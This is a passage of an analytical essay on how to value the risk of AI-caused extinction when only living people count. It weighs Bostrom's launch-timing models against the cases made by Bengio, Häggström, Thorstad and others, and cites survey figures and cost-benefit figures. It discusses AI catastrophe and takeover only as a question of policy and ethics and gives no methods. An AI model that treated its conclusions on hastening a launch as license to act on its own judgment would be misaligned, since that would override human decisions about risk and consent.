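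People who hold a person-affecting view don't accept that possible people count equally. Bostrom had considered this view ten years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*. He wrote that if nobody then alive would live to see space settled, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people on Earth. He compared this to the harm of poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that someone with this view should regard reducing the risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Which problem such a person should work on would depend on where they could do the most good.

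### Eighty lives or a hundred million

Eight billion people are alive today, so the cut that Bostrom valued at 100 million lives saves 80 of them on average.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Living people saved, on average | Lives saved on Bostrom's 2013 count |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |
| A thousandth of a percentage point | 80,000 | 100 billion |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

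Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so this would be like preventing every death in the world for 15 months. The benefit would be even greater in years of life, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children and young adults.

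Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, someone who counts only living people should pay up to $400,000 to cut existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, and up to $400 billion to cut it by a full point. Someone who accepts Bostrom's count of future lives should pay up to $500 billion for the same millionth of a point.

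Bostrom's argument therefore works almost regardless of how likely an AI catastrophe is. An argument that counts only living people works only if a catastrophe is fairly likely and a plan would make it noticeably less likely. A 20% risk would not justify any spending if nobody could change it.

### Pascal's wager

Critics say that people who worry about AI let an enormous stake compensate for a tiny probability, as Pascal's wager does. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that he exists, because the possible reward is infinite. Bengio answered these critics in his 2024 essay on arguments against taking AI safety seriously. He pointed out that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and wrote that "probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory". He added that the case for concern doesn't require assuming an infinite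 loss.

His second point is even stronger if only living people count. The loss can't exceed eight billion lives, so a one-in-a-billion risk means an expected loss of at most eight lives, which people can reasonably ignore. The critics' objection applies better to Bostrom's 2013 paper, which also considers a future with 10⁵² digital lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives on average. Anyone who accepts that calculation could use it to justify almost any project.

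The scientists sometimes rely on the size of the stakes too. In 2014 Russell asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility of catastrophe was more than infinitesimal. Bengio, in the same essay as his reply on Pascal, argues that people should pay attention to even an unlikely catastrophe because so much is at stake. If only living people count, a one-in-a-million risk of everyone dying means 8,000 expected deaths, slightly more than the number of people who die worldwide in an hour. Based on what it costs to save a life with bed nets, removing that risk completely would be worth $40 million. That is enough to fund some research, which is roughly what Russell wanted from his colleagues in 2014, but it could not justify the prohibition he endorsed in 2025.

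### The survey behind the 5%

The strength of Bengio's reply depends on the 5% figure, which comes from a survey that Katja Grace and others ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. Each person received a general question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

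| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause this? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause this? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Will future AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Will the long-run effects be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The answers aren't quite consistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row should be no higher than in the first, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Forecasts of timing were much less consistent. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

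The wording causes a bigger problem for a count of living people. The three specific questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, but disempowered people may still be alive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for a small fraction of what respondents had in mind. If it accounts for a fifth, an answer of 5% means a 1% chance that everyone dies, or 80 million expected deaths instead of 400 million. Only one question has a deadline, so answers to the others could include an extinction in 2200, which would kill practically nobody alive today.

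Critics have also questioned who took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Grace's team contacted roughly 20,000 researchers and only 15% responded, so worried people could be overrepresented. Grace has good answers. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the team paid participants, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

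That last answer largely removes the worry about bias, but if people who have barely considered the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number probably doesn't reflect much analysis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which covers a smaller survey, similarly found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although AI changed greatly in between.

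Small probabilities are hard to state, and people's answers can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a study Grace discusses, Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk came out nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who really means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This seems right, but the possibility is a problem for anyone who counts only living people. If the true figure were a million times lower than 5%, the expected loss would be 400 living people, whereas on Bostrom's count it would still be 500 million lives.

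Karger and colleagues also asked several groups in 2022 for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. These figures are better for estimating deaths among living people, since they have a deadline and cover only extinction. The expected number of deaths is about 240 million using the experts' median and 30 million using the superforecasters'.

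Later polls have not settled the matter. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this is a policy preference, not a probability estimate. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a version of Grace's first question, compared with 16.2% among her researchers, but people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the question. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

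Bengio would trust the 5% figure to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, but says it can't drive policy alone. The figure does refute the claim that only a few eccentrics in the field are worried. It can't show whether the risk is nearer 0.5% or 10%, and that difference matters much more when the billions of people who might live in the future aren't counted.

Hinton's usual figure of 10% to 20% has the same weakness, despite his long experience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also lists 20% for Bengio, over 95% for Yudkowsky and under 0.01% for LeCun, though the people on its list define "doom" differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Hinton at 50%. If doom means that everyone dies, Bengio's figure implies 1.6 billion expected deaths and LeCun's fewer than 800,000. Even 800,000 expected deaths would make AI safety a respectable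 cause, but they would not justify stopping an industry.

### What governments already pay to save lives

A government can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without settling who is right about the odds. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) use the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate a 17% chance that AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war causes one within a century. This puts an average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

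They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they think, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the measures cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is about $7 million, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion.
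- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

These assumptions are cautious. With a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

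The case is weakest on the size of the risk reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but don't derive. On their cautious assumptions, the measures would fail a cost-benefit test that counts only living Americans if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. AI is also a small part of the plan, accounting for up to $10 billion, while most of the money goes to preventing pandemics.

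Taken alone, though, the AI spending looks like a good investment. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade by 0.002 percentage points. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the century, or about 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove only about 0.2% of the risk. On the superforecasters' figure it would have to remove about 4%, which is harder but not absurd. Research on AI safety can therefore be worth funding even on a low estimate of the risk. A prohibition on superintelligence could cost far more than $10 billion, and would then have to reduce the risk by proportionally more.

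Donors face a harder test than governments because they can choose the cheapest way to save a life anywhere in the world. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates the cost to donors of preventing extinction, per year of life saved. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would have taken 32.5 years from each person on average, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk over the century and a project that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he got $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

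That cost compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care, but Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. If the risk were 10% and the same project still removed a hundredth of that risk, the cost would fall to about $920. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction is a good buy on a person-affecting view, though probably not the best one. He added that when only people alive now count, prevention is worth less if the danger is further off, because many of them will have died by then.

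### Thorstad's doubts about the astronomical sums

Counting future people may add much less than Bostrom supposed. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that possible people count fully, but disputes Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives depend on humanity surviving for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*) raised to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach one in 100 million, *r* must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%.

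Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, each century has a billion lives, and people today can change only this century's risk. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one chance in 100 million then saves 5 billion ÷ 100 million = 50 lives on average. That is fewer than Bostrom's 100 million lives, and fewer even than the 80 living people in the earlier comparison.

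When only living people count, a higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case for reducing it. A project that removes a hundredth of the risk benefits living people more if the risk is 20% than if it is 1%. But Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about the risk greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction for the sake of the distant future, because humanity probably won't last long if it is in constant danger.

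Longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes, can answer that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, the expected value of reducing the risk today is again astronomical. But this argument depends on a forecast that civilisation will stay safe for millions of years, which is much harder to defend than a forecast about AI in this century.

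### The longtermist reply

Longtermists also object that counting only living people misses most of what is bad about extinction. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought those last 80 million deaths would make a much greater difference than the first 7.92 billion, because survivors of the first war could rebuild a civilisation that might last a billion years.

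Most people don't at first see extinction as uniquely bad, but many can be persuaded. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of participants judged it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

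*Ethics of existential risk* points out that people who count only the living can still regard extinction as one of the worst things imaginable, since it would cut short every life there is. But they have less reason to put AI ahead of other catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. He puts the chance that AI does so at 10%, so a longtermist should consider AI about a hundred times as serious as nuclear war. If either disaster would kill most people, someone who counts only the living should consider AI about twice as serious.

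Shulman and Thornley take the longtermist view seriously but think it is a poor basis for government policy because it would require too much. A government that accepted the argument from astronomical stakes might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or train people to live permanently in sealed underground colonies. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces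 it by only a quarter of a point.

Refuges are the main exception. A well-stocked refuge would save few of the people now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it might allow humanity to recover from a pandemic. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would come to $1.65 billion annually. Refuges would probably help less against a hostile superintelligence than against a virus, because a superintelligence could search for the survivors.

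## Whether living people would gain from delay

Everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously, so someone who counts only living people can also argue for building superintelligence quickly. The singularitarians made that argument long before the scientists appealed to the interests of living people. In 2000, Yudkowsky named the 150,000 people who died every day among his reasons for wanting the Singularity. He also wanted it to come while all four of his grandparents were still alive. He thought that delaying it for a generation would only leave humanity with the same choices later.

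Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed depended on counting future people. He acknowledged that a person-affecting view gives more reason for speed, because people who die during a delay miss the longer lives the technology might have given them. So when Bengio, Hinton and Russell appeal to the interests of living people, they do without the premise that made caution an easy choice for Bostrom.

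### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which began to circulate in February 2026, Bostrom worked out what follows if only existing people count. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which he attributes to Russell among others, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with heart disease who will die without the operation.

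His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

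(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the right-hand side would stay the same but 1,400 would become 60, and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

Bostrom has since told critics that it would be misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk acceptable, because it shows only that life expectancy would rise and leaves out much that matters. He also seems unsure how firmly to state the conclusion. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but he calls this "plausible" in the version he posted to an online forum.

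### Choosing when to launch

In the next model, people can delay the launch. This gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. If a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting at first lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year. In the model, one person in 40 (2.5%) dies each year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life. The loss from waiting is therefore about 2 points a year, or 1.9 after a small allowance for the extra year of ordinary life, so it is slightly better to wait. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it. The gain and the loss are equal after eight months, when the risk is 18.6%.

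In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 if it removes a tenth each year). If the risk is already lower than that, the best time is now. These are some of the waits that Bostrom calculates:

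| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 50% risk, which means four billion expected deaths.

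The best level of risk at launch doesn't depend on today's risk. If new safety techniques cut a developer's risk from 50% to 20%, and research still removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the developer would launch almost nine years sooner at the same 18.6% risk. Binder reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should gamble more, so spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely.

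Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. If 2.5% of eight billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. People have 40 years left on average because most are fairly young and won't die for decades. With the real death rate, and allowing for its rise as people age, the best risk at launch in the first example falls from 18.6% to about 7%, and the best wait grows from eight months to nearly ten years. So even with a 1,400-year prize, living people could gain from a much longer delay than the table suggests.

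Bostrom adds three refinements, which partly cancel out. With discounting at 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 count as 33, so the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, that limit rises to 72%. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting even makes an earlier launch better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, since most people value ten extra years more when they expect to live for 30 than when they expect to live for 1,390. This lowers the limit to about 61%. With all three refinements, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at a risk of about 21% is still the best choice in the model.

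### A pause near the end

The model so far has used a constant pace for safety research. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after someone has built a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and get its help. In one scenario, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. A 20% risk then falls to about 14% after 0.3 years and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Another five years would lower it only to about 8%, while people went on dying, so the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

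If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, it may be best to hurry. In a scenario where building it would otherwise take five years and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also make the launch depend on safety tests, even rather poor ones. In another version of the five-year scenario, where nobody knows the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

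This advice depends on the assumption that all the danger comes at launch. If systems become dangerous while companies are still building them, hurrying exposes people to that danger with less protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses when danger arises during development. A late pause is favoured because more capable models can make safety research more productive, and because findings about weak models may not carry over to strong ones. If half of what researchers know stays useful after each step up in capability, only a quarter does after two. But a late pause leaves people unprotected against earlier hazards and lets existing safety knowledge go out of date. Which pause is better therefore depends on how dangerous the earlier stages are, which Bostrom's model leaves out.

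Bostrom also thinks a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Research might move to less cooperative countries or into the military. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress more explosive afterwards. A brief pause might become permanent because the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of leaders has its own reasons to wait. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead over competitors on extra precautions, but he puts today's leads at a few months, too short for the 1.3-year pause. A pause of that length would need competitors or governments to agree. He suggests the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

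He deliberately leaves out arcane considerations and the interests of future generations, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Bengio's reply

In his 2024 essay, Bengio had already answered people who want to accelerate AI for its benefits. He imagined medical breakthroughs that quickly double life expectancy, at the risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom and democracy. In that case, he wrote, "the accelerationist bet is not worth much". He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later and invest in controlling the risks. He added that many people who make accelerationist arguments are extremely rich or lobby for technology companies. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't identify an error in Bostrom's arithmetic.

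Bengio's example doesn't support his conclusion if only years of life count. Suppose launching would double remaining life from 40 years to 80 but carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then gives more expected years than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 80 > 40, which is true for any risk below 50%. Others have attributed to Bengio a 20% chance of doom, well below that threshold. To reject launching, he needs a better option than never launching, values other than years of life, or doubts about the benefits.

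He does offer a better option, which is to get the same cures later and more safely. Suppose that AI tools too limited to threaten anyone would double people's remaining years after a ten-year wait. At the present death rate, about 8% of people would die during the wait. The rest would live ten ordinary years, then double the 33 or so they had left. On average, people would get about 70 more years, compared with 80 if superintelligence brought the cures today and killed nobody. Launching today would then be worthwhile only if the risk is below about 12%, or about 7% if superintelligence would give people 1,400 years. The safer option lowers the limit far more than any of Bostrom's refinements. People should wait if the risk is 20%, but not if it is 5%, the median answer in surveys of AI researchers.

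This reply depends on limited AI being able to produce the cures. Bostrom agrees that better medicine from another source would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safety research and face a lower risk of dying than they now face in waiting ten. One reader complained online that Bostrom models several rates of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late, when the AI available for medical research would be most capable.

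### Risk aversion

People may also reject Bengio's bet simply because they don't want to gamble with their lives. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even with $10,000 thrown in. In his main risk-averse model, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. This changes the limits on the risk as follows, without discounting or any improvement in quality:

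| | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | Remaining life doubles to 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 50% |
| With risk aversion | 93% | 40% |

Ordinary risk aversion therefore explains why people refuse the coin flip, but not why they would refuse a 10% risk. They would refuse that risk only if the power were below about 0.15, and the health economists Bostrom draws on typically find values between 0.65 and 0.85. Someone who turns down a doubled lifespan at a 10% risk is either far more cautious than the people in those studies or cares about something besides the length of their own life.

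### Children and the future of humanity

Many people care more about their children than about living longer themselves, and most children could wait a few decades for superintelligence. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait that long, so concern for older relatives may roughly offset concern for children. But if a launch of superintelligence went wrong, Bengio's grandchild would lose nearly a whole life, while a grandparent would lose a few ordinary years, so the two concerns may not be equally strong.

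Concern for humanity's survival doesn't cancel out in this way. Häggström objects that Bostrom counts the welfare of living people but ignores most of their preferences, including Häggström's own wish that there be future generations. A person can want future generations without accepting astronomical stakes or holding that merely possible people have interests. Critics in the online discussion made the same point. One suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

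Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations in debt. A commenter on his side added that birth rates are falling and that most people don't initially see extinction as uniquely bad. These are good reasons to doubt that most people are longtermists, but people can care less about future generations than about the present one and still care whether there are any.

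Even a modest concern for future generations justifies a much longer delay. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that assumption would justify waiting almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of nearly 19%. Someone willing to make that sacrifice can accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and still agree with Bengio.

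### Freedom

The possible losses in Bengio's bet include freedom and democracy, whereas Bostrom's models count every outcome in which people survive as a success. Several commenters thought the loss of freedom was the biggest omission, because a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and use it to rule everyone else permanently. One commenter replied that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work better, but others answered that some rulers enjoy dominating people.

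Very long lives would make such an outcome worse. Suppose that a year under this kind of rule is as bad as an ordinary year is good, and that the launch kills nobody. If the probability of oppression is *y*, launching is worthwhile when (1 − 2*y*) × 1,400 > 40, so *y* must be below 49%. If lives only double in length, the limit is 25%. People who would rather live under a dictator than die will set higher limits, but for anyone who shares Bengio's fear, the danger of oppression adds to the danger of extinction. Safety research that makes an AI more obedient may not reduce the danger of oppression, because an obedient AI would also obey a dictator.

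### Doubts about 1,400-year lives

The 1,400-year figure depends on the assumption that a successful launch immediately gives everyone on Earth the health of a 20-year-old. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from slightly weaker AI to take time, because they must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Some commenters doubted that the poor would get the treatments at all.

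Doubt about the benefits lowers the highest acceptable risk of launching, but that limit can remain large. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40, they can expect 176 years on average, and the limit is 77%. If the chance is only 1%, they can expect about 54 years, and the limit is still 25%. As in Pascal's wager, a tiny probability of an enormous benefit is enough to justify a large risk, even though the argument counts only living people.

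Some people deny that so many extra years would be worth much. Hinton may be one of them, since he thinks living forever would be a big mistake. Bostrom uses the name "full cup" for a similar view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He grants that this view would justify much longer delays, since most young people will reach 70 anyway, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

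### Consent

Unlike a patient offered surgery, people could not refuse the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström argued for informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks that the average person, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd. Overriding such people on the grounds that they don't understand their real interests would be paternalism, and he doesn't favour paternalism with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

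In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. He also expects whoever decides about superintelligence to use a less than ideal process, so it is worth knowing what would serve people's interests. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any company the right to act on the result.

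Häggström's rule also has a problem, because it treats waiting as the default. People die during any wait, and nobody asks them whether they agree to it. One supporter of Bostrom argued that a government that blocks a cure harms patients as surely as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. A critic replied that the disease harms them rather than the government, and that nobody has a right to an undiscovered cure. The critic seems right that imposing a deadly risk on people needs more justification than failing to rescue them. But how much more is a matter of judgement, and a dying person may reasonably disagree with a 20-year-old about it.

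Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom defines the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would condemn the plan, and the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the plan would make people's lives far more unequal. Both points are reasonable, but his models leave them out.

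Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a case for haste while leaving himself room to disown it as a mere exercise in person-affecting ethics. Bostrom accepts that people may well quote the paper as a case for haste. He says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics lets several theories influence a decision.

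## Whether the restated case persuaded more people

Removing a doubtful premise makes an argument easier to defend, but it may not persuade more people. Listeners may care more about who is speaking or what they have seen AI do.

More people now think of AI as a threat to humanity, but it's hard to tell whether the message, the speakers or the technology persuaded them, because all three changed around 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave most people their first experience of a capable language model. Within months, famous scientists were warning of catastrophe but leaving out the transhumanists' cosmic hopes.

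### The one-sentence statement

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known version of the restated case. The 22-word statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention future generations, the odds of extinction or what anyone should do about the risk, so a longtermist and someone concerned only with people alive today could both sign it.

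In a poll days later, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many objectors thought other threats were more imminent, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% expected people to keep AI under control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two later polls that used the same sentence, in which 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Without a poll from before ChatGPT for comparison, these figures can't show whether the scientists changed anyone's mind.

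The Munk Debate in Toronto that June was a more direct test. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark beforehand. Their share fell by a few points afterwards, so they lost under the debate's rules, which award the win to the side that gains votes. But each side had a Turing laureate, so the audience couldn't simply defer to the more famous scientist, and Bengio and Tegmark started with more supporters to lose than opponents to win over.

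### What the long-term future adds to the message

The older case relied on people caring about an immense future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people do so without prompting. They adapted Parfit's thought experiment so that the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of people. Participants judge extinction uniquely bad if they think the step from 80% dying to everyone dying is worse than the step from nobody dying to 80% dying. Shulman and Thornley cite the British results, but Schubert and his colleagues also tested three other groups.

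The table gives the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Participants | No prompt | Reminded of the long-term future | Told the future would be a utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People whose main cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | not tested | 95% |

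Most people don't find human extinction uniquely bad, though nearly all of those who devote themselves to preventing it do. The transhumanists were therefore appealing to an intuition that most of their listeners probably lacked. Listeners may have lacked it partly because people think first of the victims. When a hypothetical catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the share of people in Britain who found extinction uniquely bad doubled to 47%. In the US the share rose only to 29%, an increase that could be due to chance.

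The utopian description more than tripled the share in both countries, so the scientists may have dropped a useful part of the message. But participants only had to assume the utopia, while a speaker who promises one in public also has to make people believe in it.

People can also judge extinction uniquely bad and still want the government to deal with healthcare first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. A separate group of 251 ranked it sixth among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but their median answer for how high the chance would have to be to make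 it the top priority was 30%.

Coleman and his co-authors then tried to change people's priorities in two ways. In one experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk to a city of one million, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. The probability at which this group would put extinction first was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other group. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers when asked to divide resources between extinction risk and issues such as healthcare.

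In the other experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to reason with expected values, as Bostrom does. The lesson didn't change their priorities either. It even seems to have made them less worried, since they put the chance of extinction at 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no lesson.

Neither experiment emphasized future generations, and both concerned extinction from any cause, so they test the older case only indirectly. But they suggest that the scientists lost little public support by leaving out Bostrom's calculations about future lives.

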